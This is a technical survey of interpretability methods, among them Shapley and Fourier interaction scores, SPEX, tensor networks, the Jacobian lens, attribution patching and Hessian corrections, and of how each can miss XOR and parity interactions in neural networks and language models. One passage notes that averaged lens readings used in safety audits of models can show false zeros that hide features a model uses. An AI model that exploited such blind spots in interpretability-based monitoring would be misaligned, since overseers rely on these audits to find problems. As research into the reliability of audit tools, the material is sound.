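The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's second differences over all contexts. In a parity of three features, these differences cancel and the index is zero. Single-feature Shapley values do detect a parity of three, and the pair index detects a parity of four, so checking both orders catches more parities than checking either alone.

Faith-Banzhaf fits a function with groups of up to ℓ features to the outputs at all corners. With ℓ = 2, the best fit to a parity of three or more features is a constant, so all its scores are 0. Shapley-Taylor detects every feature of a parity, but it divides the triple's effect among the pairs, so its scores show pairwise effects that no pair has on its own. With the centre as baseline, it gives 0 to each feature of s1·s2·s3 and ⅓ to each pair.

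An analysis of variance, the classical technique for dividing an outcome's variation among factors, behaves like Faith-Banzhaf. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places a grid over the inputs of a trained network, fits a model with single-feature and pairwise effects to the network's outputs, and leaves all larger interactions in a residual. For independent, balanced features, a three-way parity lies entirely in that residual, so the pairwise maps are blank and the fit leaves 100 per cent of the variance unexplained. Checking the unexplained share helps avoid mistaking a blank map for evidence that nothing interacts.

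### The number of groups

Raising the limit rapidly increases the number of runs. Among 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 groups of five. Computing the coefficients of all groups of up to five features requires one run per group, or about 79 million runs. At 1,000 runs per second, this takes 22 hours for a single input.

One way to reduce the search is to build large groups of features from smaller ones. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, measure the interaction of k features by their k-th mixed derivative and replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation. Their method, T-NID, scores every combination up to a chosen order, then extends only the highest-scoring ones.

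Starting the search from pairs is justified because features can interact as a group of k only if all their subgroups of k − 1 interact as well. This is true of a function as a whole, but may be false near one point. At the centre, all pair derivatives of s1·s2·s3 are 0, so a search that starts from pairs there would drop the triple. T-NID averages over four data points, one of which is the point closest to the mean. If the features are yes-or-no, that point is still a corner, where the pair derivatives are nonzero. If the features are continuous and centred on zero, the point may lie close to the centre, and the search then depends on the other three points to detect the pairs.

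Lerman and colleagues tested how well T-NID separates real interactions from false ones in artificial functions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. T-NID averaged 0.76 for groups of three features, 0.78 for groups of four and 0.97 for groups of five. NID, an earlier method that reads interactions from a network's weights, averaged 0.08, 0.75 and 0.92. The test counted only interactions that at least one of the two methods returned, so a real interaction that both missed didn't lower either score. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the two methods but hard to interpret on their own.

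### One coefficient instead of many

The growth in the number of terms is partly an effect of the coding. In 0/1 coding, the parity of ten features has 1,023 products with coefficients of up to 512. In ±1 coding, it is a single product. Writing a function as a weighted sum of such products is called its Fourier transform, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Over all 2^n combinations of n features, the coefficient of a group T is

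F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · f(S)

where S is the set of features that are on. For parity with outputs 0 and 1, F is ½ for the empty group, −½ for the full group and 0 for everything else. The coefficients also distinguish one three-way term from three pairs, because the former has one nonzero coefficient of size three and the latter has three of size two.

When only a few features are relevant, we can compute the whole transform. Suppose a network with 100 features computes the parity of five of them. Flipping one feature at a time identifies the five in 101 runs, and 32 more runs cover all their combinations. These 133 runs replace a search among 75 million groups of five. This method finds a feature only if flipping it alone changes the output, so it misses features that have an effect only alongside others that are absent. It also takes too many runs if dozens of features affect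 the output, since 30 features have about a billion combinations.

The number of Fourier coefficients in an output also depends on how we switch features off. If we replace each feature of a ±1 parity with its opposite value, the output is a single product, up to sign, and has one nonzero coefficient. If we instead replace features with the neutral value 0, the parity becomes an AND, which is nonzero only when every feature is present. An AND of k features has 2^k coefficients of equal size, so three features give eight coefficients of size ⅛, and ten give 1,024 of size 1/1,024. Placeholder words and average activations may act as neutral values, in which case a parity also has many small coefficients instead of one large one.

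### Searching for large coefficients

If a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, an algorithm can find the large ones without listing all groups. Kushilevitz and Mansour presented one in 1991 and published the journal version, *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, in 1993. Their algorithm divides all groups into those that contain the first feature and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each half. It discards any half whose sum is below a threshold, divides what remains by the second feature, and continues through the last feature.

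The estimates don't require the individual coefficients, only an average of products of outputs from pairs of inputs that agree on all undecided features and differ at random on the decided ones. For outputs of ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² branches can have a sum of θ² or more at any stage. For a single parity among 100 features, one branch survives each stage and the search needs 200 estimates, or 8,000 runs with 20 pairs of inputs per estimate. The algorithm works for groups of any size, but it requires running the model on arbitrary inputs, and it fails if the function is spread over many small coefficients.

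*SPEX* chooses all its inputs in advance, which makes it possible to run them in parallel. It works as follows:

1. It draws eight random sets of features and combines them in all 256 ways to form 256 masks, which specify the features to replace. Transforming the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of a different part of the coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one.
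2. It repeats the 256 runs with an additional set of features switched in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of these features and otherwise keeps its sign. The pattern of signs over several such sets identifies the group.
3. It does this for three independent draws, subtracts the coefficients it has found from the remaining sums and repeats the search.

Switching one feature at a time in the second step would require 100 sets for 100 features. *SPEX* takes its sets from an error-correcting code and needs about t·log(n) sets for n features, where t is the number of errors the code can correct. The total is about 3·256·t·log(n) runs. With t = 5 and a base-2 logarithm, this is about 25,500 runs for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many features require about 50% more runs.

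The choice of t also limits which parities the decoder can recover. The proof guarantees that the decoder identifies a group if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, the guarantee allows two wrong signs for a parity of three and none for a parity of five. The decoder cannot recover a parity of six, even if the network computes nothing else, because it searches only within a distance of t.

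The other requirement is sparsity. With 200 large coefficients, each has about a 46 per cent chance of being alone in its sum in any one draw, and about an 84 per cent chance of being alone in at least one of the three. Subtracting the isolated coefficients exposes most of the others. With thousands of comparable coefficients, almost every sum contains several of them, and the search can't start. This failure is detectable because *SPEX* also measures how well the recovered coefficients predict the outputs for 10,000 new random masks.

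In one test, a language model answered a question from 128 sentences, and *SPEX* found the strongest three-way interaction among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. In another, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem wrongly, and *SPEX* found a negative four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These results show that language models use groups of three and four features, but not that they compute parities, since a question that needs three sentences together is more naturally an AND.

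ProxySPEX uses decision trees instead of the code, and the way trees grow explains why it assumes that large groups come with strong smaller ones. At each step, the algorithm splits the data on the feature that best separates high outputs from low ones. In a parity of three balanced features, splitting on any one or two of them leaves the same average output in every part. Only the third split separates the outputs, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing the first two. In x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, each of the three splits separates the outputs further.

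Butler and colleagues tested the assumption by listing the groups of features with the largest coefficients and counting how often removing one feature from a group gave another group on the list. The rate was above 80 per cent on all 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning. It would be 50 per cent for a lone parity and a constant, and close to zero for a list of unrelated parities. An AND scores 100 per cent because all its subgroups also have coefficients. The measurements therefore fit networks that mostly combine features by AND or OR, as Schwenke and Atzmueller expect.

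These results don't exclude occasional parities. Butler and colleagues obtained the coefficients from SPEX, which only found groups up to a size limit, and stopped once the coefficients explained 90 per cent of the variance. The remaining variance could come from interactions of a different kind. Although the number of runs fell tenfold, computing time fell only about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger model that connects images and text.

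### Tensor networks

A function of n yes-or-no features, each coded as 0 or 1, has 2^n coefficients, which we can arrange as a tensor, a table with n dimensions. A tensor network stores this table as a chain or tree of small tables that reproduce it when multiplied together. The size of the small tables depends on the full table's rank across each cut that divides the features into two groups. This rank is the smallest number of products that sum to the full table, where each product multiplies a table for one group by a table for the other.

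Parity is an ideal case because, in 0/1 coding, it is a constant minus a single product, so its rank is at most 2 for any number of features. A chain of about 800 numbers can represent the parity of 100 features exactly, although the full table has 2^100 entries. A sum of ten different parities has rank at most 11, one for each product and one for the combined constant, whether or not subgroups of their features matter. The AND of ten features has rank 1, even though it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients.

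Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use this structure to avoid running all combinations. They first fit a tensor network to the model they want to explain. For the Shapley value of feature i, they give every other feature the same degree of presence t and measure how much the output changes when feature i is added. This change is a polynomial in t whose coefficient of t^s is the total effect of feature i over all sets of s other features. They evaluate the polynomial at n values of t to find its coefficients, then take a weighted sum of the coefficients to get the Shapley value.

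When all three features are on, adding a feature changes the parity by +1 for the empty set, −1 for each of the two one-feature sets, and +1 for the two-feature set. The polynomial is 1 − 2t + t². The Shapley weights for sets of these three sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value is 1/3 − 2/6 + 1/3 = 1/3, as before.

With n features, a Shapley value takes 2n passes through the tensor network, and an interaction of k features takes 2^k·(n − k + 1). For 100 features, this is 200 passes for one feature and 784 for one triple. The method needs few passes per group but doesn't reduce the number of groups, so computing all triples still takes about 127 million passes. On standard tabular data sets, Heidari and colleagues report that the method runs 25 to 1,000 times as fast as a sampling method with similar accuracy, when the time spent fitting the tensor network is spread over many inputs.

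The scores are exact for the fitted network, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the network fits it. If the two differ by at most ε on every combination of features, a Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and an interaction of k features by at most 2^k·ε. An ε of 0.05 allows an error of up to 0.4 for three features and 1.6 for five. ε must cover the largest difference over all combinations, which can be large even when the average error is small.

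A small tensor network can represent a parity, but fitting may not find it. Gradient training can fail on large parities for the same reasons it does in ordinary networks. If the fit misses the parity and always returns ½, every feature and every group gets a score of exactly zero. The user can detect this by comparing the fit with the original model on new feature combinations, including ones that differ in a single feature.

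## Applying the checks inside language models

The test functions so far came with a list of features. In a language model, we must first choose which activation directions to score, and this choice can determine whether a first-order score detects an XOR. Calculations without a citation follow directly from the formulas.

### XOR along its own direction

Suppose an early layer represents two features in ±1 coding along perpendicular directions u1 and u2, and a later layer adds their product along a third direction u3:

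h = s1·u1 + s2·u2 + s1·s2·u3

If the output depends only on the last component, its derivatives are as follows.

| Direction | Early layer, one input | Early layer, average over balanced inputs | Later layer, every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | s2, so +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | s1, so +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| u3 | not yet in use | – | 1 |

At the later layer, a first-order score for u3 detects the XOR, and averaging can't cancel it. The zeros for u1 and u2 at that layer are correct, because the network has already computed their product and no longer uses the two components. Both features still determine the output. A zero at one layer shows only that the later layers don't use that direction, so the same feature is worth scoring at earlier layers too.

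Someone who suspects a particular pair of features can estimate u3 from data. With balanced inputs, the mean activation when the two features agree minus the mean when they differ equals 2·u3.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of logical operations, takes up Marks's 2024 observation that such XOR directions are common in language models. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contained a negation. Marks trained a linear probe, which classifies activations by a single weighted sum, on 80 per cent of the statements. On the rest, the probe recognised the XOR of name and negation almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for this XOR.

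Marks also subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the statements without negation. A probe could then no longer detect the negation, but it could still detect the XOR. The formula for h predicts this, since the subtraction removes the component along u2 and leaves the one along u3.

An accuracy of 75 per cent would not have shown that the probe detects XOR, because a probe that detects OR also classifies three of the four combinations correctly. A preliminary attempt with another model and other features reached only 75 per cent for XOR.

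The model may compute many combinations of features in case a later layer uses one, but an XOR direction can also arise as a by-product. In ±1 coding, AND equals ¼·(1 + s1 + s2 + s1·s2), so a probe can get the XOR by subtracting the two separate features from the output of any neuron that computes AND. Interference between features also produces an XOR term. If the network represents the first feature slightly more strongly when the second is present, the activation contains s1·(1 + ε·s2), which includes ε·s1·s2.

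A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the XOR. We can test whether it does by shifting the activation along u3 and running the remaining layers. If the XOR is a by-product that no later layer uses, the output won't change, and a first-order score of zero for u3 is correct.

XOR directions also raise a problem for probes. If the second feature is off in all the training data, the first feature and the XOR have the same value, so a probe for the first feature may partly rely on the XOR. The two have opposite values when the second feature is on, so Marks argued that probes should fail on new data where it is on, yet they often work.

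The relative strength of the two signals can explain this. Suppose the first feature shifts the activation by ±3 along u1 and the XOR shifts it by ±1 along u3. The smallest weights that fit the training data are 0.3 and 0.1, which give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 when the first feature is on. If the second feature is also on, the XOR term changes sign and the result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the probe still works. If both signals had the same strength, the result would be 0.

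*Compressed Computation* finds such a difference in its toy model. Either a feature or the XOR can be read from the outputs of four groups of neurons, using weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 for the feature and 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 for the XOR. These weight vectors have lengths of about 6.8 and 16.3, so a training method that penalises large weights will usually select the feature. This explains how readable XORs and working probes can coexist, but a result from a toy model can't establish that LLaMA-2-13B works the same way.

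### The Jacobian lens

Probes require someone to propose the features first. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs no such list. Their Jacobian lens translates an activation into the words that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the matrix

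J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation in layer ℓ at text position t, and h_final,t' is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t'. The average is over all such pairs in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result and applies the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary.

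Averaging derivatives over contexts can hide an XOR effect. Suppose an activation a changes a word's score by a·b, where b is +1 in a share p of the contexts and −1 in the rest. The averaged derivative with respect to a is 2p − 1, so the lens retains 0.8 of the effect when p = 0.9 and none when p = ½, even though a changes the score in every context. If b is constant within each prompt, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03 at p = ½, so the estimate will probably be close to zero in practice too.

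Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative across prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to express a concept, because the derivative for one prompt mixes that tendency with the prompt's particular use of the concept. An activation that makes a word more likely in half of the contexts and less likely in the other half has no general tendency towards that word, so the average should be zero. They also say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

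The zero is misleading if someone concludes from it that the model doesn't use the feature. This could happen in safety audits, for which Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens. In their examples, the lens revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a bug in code and had flagged search results as a possible attempt to manipulate the model. Auditors can make findings like these with an incomplete lens, but they need a complete one to conclude that there is no problem.

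The choice of layer also matters. If the model has already multiplied a and b and represents the product along a separate direction, the derivative for that direction no longer depends on b, and the lens can detect it. So the lens may miss a feature in one layer but detect its XOR with another feature in the next.

### When the averaged derivative is a good summary

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse how well an averaged derivative can represent a nonlinear network. Let f map an activation h to the average of the later final-layer activations. If h has a normal distribution, then

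E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear fit to f that has the smallest mean squared error over all the data. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which SmoothHess is also based on.

Even the best linear fit leaves an error when f is curved, and for a product it can fail to explain any of the output's variance. Suppose h consists of two independent features a and b, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and f = a·b. The averaged derivatives and the slopes of the best linear fit are all 0, so the fit explains none of the output's variance, which is 1. A linear fit also explains none of the variance for a symmetric code with f = s² if s has a normal distribution around 0.

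When h isn't normally distributed, the averaged derivative can also differ from the slope of the best linear fit. For example, if f = tanh(5·x) and x is clustered tightly around −1 and +1, the averaged derivative is about 0.0009, because f saturates and is nearly flat at both clusters, while the best linear fit has slope 1. A linear fit therefore recovers a feature that the averaged derivative misses. For a balanced XOR, the averaged derivative and the slopes of the best linear fit are all zero.

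In tests on the language model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors are smaller for layers closer to the output. They suggest this is one reason the lens gives uninterpretable results in early layers. To get the total error, they add the squared error of the linear fit to the squared difference between the two slope matrices. This sum is correct only if the activations' components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the trend is better supported than the exact error sizes.

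They also improved the lens by keeping only the pairs of text positions with the largest derivatives. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pairs raised their measure of how widely the lens shows the expected intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks, but keeping only the top 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. This selection can't undo the cancellation in an XOR, because it goes by size and the derivatives +1 and −1 are the same size. The six tasks, which include word association, poetry and typing errors, don't test XOR or parity, and the researchers describe the work as in progress.

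### Coherence across contexts

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe the cancellation exactly. For a direction v of length 1, they split the length of J·v into three factors:

length of J·v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

The magnitude is the average length of the change in the final layer when the activation moves along v. Lag coherence measures how much these changes agree across later text positions, and context coherence measures how much they agree across contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the example a·b, the magnitude and lag coherence are both 1 and the context coherence is |2p − 1|, so at p = ½ the product is zero only because the context coherence is zero.

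They also prove that the directions favoured by the lens can account for an arbitrarily small part of the variation in the activations. In their example, two directions have equally strong effects, but the effect of one is constant while the effect of the other changes sign across contexts and positions. The lens retains only the first, even if almost all of the variation lies along the second.

One task in the experiments of Ostrow and colleagues amounts to an XOR. A hidden state is either +1 or −1, and tokens occasionally reveal it. A second variable, the key, determines whether the next token shows the state correctly or reversed. To recover the state, the model must multiply the token's value by the key. If p is the probability that the token shows the state correctly, the theory predicts a context coherence of 2p − 1.

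One task combined three such states. Its exact solution, a Bayes filter, gives predicted coherences of 0, 0.75 and 1. In two-layer transformers trained on the task, the measured coherences followed the same order but were closer together, and the state with a predicted coherence of 0 had a measured value far above 0.

Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information that doesn't depend on context. Alternatively, the transformer may have multiplied the token's value by the key before the layer in question. The lens would then measure the effect of the recovered state, which doesn't change sign. Patching the key and the recovered state separately would help distinguish these explanations.

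The theory predicts complete cancellation only if the computation after the layer under study still depends on the key. The experiment therefore supports the formula, but it also shows that an XOR in the data doesn't guarantee a zero in the lens.

To see how averaging affects large models, researchers computed 768 derivative matrices for each of four language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts included encyclopaedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along different directions. In all four models, the averaged matrix had a different profile of singular values from the individual matrices. So the average isn't typical of the individual matrices, but the comparison didn't reveal any specific feature that the lens missed.

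For a direction with no clear lens reading, we can calculate the length of its effect in each context before averaging. A large average length and a context coherence close to 0 mean that the model uses the direction but its effect depends on the context. The mean squared gradient serves the same purpose. If the length and the coherence are both small, saturation remains a possible explanation, and only a full-sized change to the activation can rule it out.

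Ostrow and colleagues offer a modified lens for effects that change sign from one text position to the next. It multiplies the derivatives by a regular wave before averaging them over positions. If the effect is +1, −1, +1 and so on, a wave with the same pattern makes every term +1. In their toy task, the modified lens favoured the states whose rhythm matched the wave. No fixed wave can align the signs in the a·b example, because the sign of b depends on the context rather than the position.

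### Attribution patching

The lens describes an average over many contexts. To explain a behavior on a single prompt, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. This makes the full-sized change recommended for checking a zero attribution, here to an internal activation. Each component needs a separate run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

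Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. If n is the activation of a component, the estimate is

(n_other − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the output measure and the derivative comes from the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

XOR by itself causes no false zero here. For L = s1·s2, the estimated effect of flipping one feature is exact and equals −2 at some corners and +2 at others. These effects would cancel in a plain average over prompts, but Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so both features score 2.

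Flat regions are more of a problem, and they occur in the attention mechanism of language models, which determines how much information one position takes from another. A softmax turns attention scores into weights between 0 and 1. If only one score varies and it is 10 above the value that gives it a weight of 0.5, its weight is 0.99995 and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.000045. Lowering the score by 10 reduces the weight to 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts a reduction of only 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

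Kramár and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the components that determine attention weights takes less computation than two more forward passes. On one set of prompts for Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, this correction reduced false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from their two corrections.

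Their second type of false negative occurs when a component affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through a later layer is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is about 0. This cancellation happens within a single prompt, unlike the XOR cancellation, which happens across contexts.

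To reveal such components, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time, add the absolute values of the resulting estimates, and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer network, the estimate is 1.00 when they block the layer that carries the indirect effect and 0 when they block any other layer. The final score is 1/11, or about 0.09. It is close to the true total only by coincidence, but because it isn't zero, the component can now be detected. The method takes one extra backward pass per layer.

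Part of the supporting evidence is three striking false negatives that this procedure corrected. In two of them, the components' direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect if two large effects nearly cancelled. In the third, the component had no direct effect, so a different kind of cancellation must have caused the false negative.

Kramár and colleagues also estimate how much the method has missed by setting aside the components with large effects and patching random subsets of the rest. This can reveal joint effects that single patches miss. For x1·x2 at (0, 0), patching either feature alone has no effect, so an attribution of zero doesn't count as a false negative when compared with single patches. But if each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being in a subset, a quarter of the subsets contain both and turn the output on.

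### Second-order corrections to patching

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next Taylor term to the estimate. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

A Hessian-vector product computes H·δ without building the full Hessian. It differentiates the output once, takes the dot product of the gradient with δ, and differentiates the result again. This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

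For the symmetric code, the correction is exact from any starting point, not only the inactive state. For example, replacing s = +1 with −1 gives −4 from the gradient and +4 from the second term, for the correct total of 0.

Saturation is harder to handle because the second derivative at the starting point is also small. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into K equal steps and calculates both derivatives at the start of each step. The table shows the results for tanh(5·s1·s2) when s1 changes from +1 to −1 and s2 stays at +1.

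| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.002 |
| One step with the second-order term | −0.02 |
| Two steps | −5.01 |
| Five steps | −1.72 |
| Ten steps | −2.00 |
| True change | −2.00 |

With two steps, the second starts where the function is steepest, so the estimate is far too large. The error with K steps has an upper limit proportional to 1/K², but each additional step need not improve the estimate. Repeating the calculation with a different K is a simple check.

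Zhang and Wang decide which components need correction by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the saturated example this ratio is 10, which correctly indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable. They treat the ratio as infinite when the first-order estimate is exactly 0, so their procedure also flags a component with a zero gradient. But computing the ratio requires computing the whole one-step correction, so checking every component takes as much work as correcting every component once. The selection therefore saves computation only when the correction uses several steps.

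The tests covered five families of language models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82 per cent. In the hardest setting for smaller models, it was more accurate than Integrated Gradients run with 3.5 times as much computation. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly correlated with the curvature of the whole network's response (r = 0.04), and a correction based only on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

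These are good reasons to use the method for single components, but it doesn't search for interacting pairs. The correction uses only each component's own part of the Hessian. Zhang and Wang leave out the mixed terms because calculating them for all pairs of n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. For s1·s2 at the centre, both single-component estimates are 0. Someone who already suspects a pair can apply the formula to both components together. Changing both from 0 to 1 then gives a second-order term of 1, the correct joint effect. The tests replaced names or random tokens in prompts and included two standard benchmarks, one for identifying the right person in a sentence and one for comparing numbers, but none isolates an XOR or a parity.

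*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of real patches to estimate the errors in attribution patching, then corrects the estimates for other components on the same prompt or for the same component on other prompts. This works if the errors follow a pattern. For tanh(5·s1·s2), the linear estimate is almost 0 and the true effect of flipping s1 is about −2·s1·s2, so the error is about −2 in half of the contexts and +2 in the other half. A correction based only on a component's average error would be 0, so the correction would have to depend on context to recover the effect. The paper also cautions that accurate estimates for isolated components don't guarantee a correct account of components that change together.

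### Second derivatives for whole tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the Hessian to score the tokens in a prompt. Their aim is to avoid the false zeros of first-order scores. The score of token i for a predicted token is

M_i · (β·S_i + γ·I_i)

M_i measures how much information can flow from the token to the prediction through attention. S_i is the size of the Hessian entries for the token. I_i measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The user chooses the weights β and γ.

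One of the motivating examples for HETA is the softplus function ln(1 + e^z) at large negative z, where its slope is almost zero. But the second derivative is almost zero there too, and at z = −10 both are about 0.000045. If z rises from −10 to 0, the function increases by 0.693, while the first- and second-order terms add up to only 0.0027, about 1/250 of that. On the flat side of a ReLU, both derivatives are exactly 0. Pramanik and colleagues support their argument with a Taylor formula that uses the Hessian at an unspecified point between the start and end of the change, but HETA calculates the Hessian only at the input.

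The Hessian part of the score also leaves out interactions between tokens, because S_i uses only second derivatives with respect to the entries of token i's own embedding. Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings, s1 and s2, and the model's logit for an answer is s1·s2. The only nonzero second derivative of this logit is the mixed one, which S_i doesn't include.

HETA differentiates the logarithm of the answer's probability, so S_i isn't zero in this case. With two possible answers, the second derivative for each token has size 0.20 at every corner. However, the softmax alone gives the additive score s1 + s2 nonzero second derivatives too, with size 0.10 at (1, 1).

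Masking, in contrast, detects both tokens. If the mask acts like the neutral value 0, masking either token changes the probability of the answer at (1, 1) from 0.73 to 0.50, which gives I_i = 0.11 for each. A token that has no effect on the model's output gets 0. HETA can therefore identify the relevant tokens in an XOR, but mainly through masking rather than the Hessian.

The reported tests don't include XOR or parity, or any case that would separate these contributions. Three existing data sets cover related words far apart in a text, people's motives in stories, and biographies. In a fourth, with 2,000 examples, an irrelevant story precedes the passage that answers a question.

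On the fourth data set, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, compared with 3.35 to 3.78 for the next best method. The score is the attribution to the relevant words minus the attribution to the story, after scaling all attributions to add up to 1. HETA's attributions are nonnegative, so this formula can't give it a score above 1. The published figures must therefore use some further scaling, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

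### Jet expansions

A jet is a Taylor polynomial that includes all terms up to a chosen order. Jet expansions suit transformers because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Expanding the next layer around a point therefore gives separate terms for individual earlier components and for groups of them. If two components contribute s1/2 and s2/2 and the next layer squares their sum, the result is ¼·s1² + ¼·s2² + ½·s1·s2. The last term is the XOR, which a first-order jet around 0 omits.

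Within a single layer, the order of the jet limits the size of the parity it can isolate. If a layer cubes s1 + s2 + s3, the expansion contains 6·s1·s2·s3, and capturing that term requires a third-order jet. Over several layers, lower orders can be enough. Suppose one layer computes s1·s2 and s3·s4, and the next multiplies the two results. A second-order jet for each layer reproduces the parity of all four features exactly, as long as combining the two polynomials drops no terms. A single second-order expansion of the whole network around the centre gives 0.
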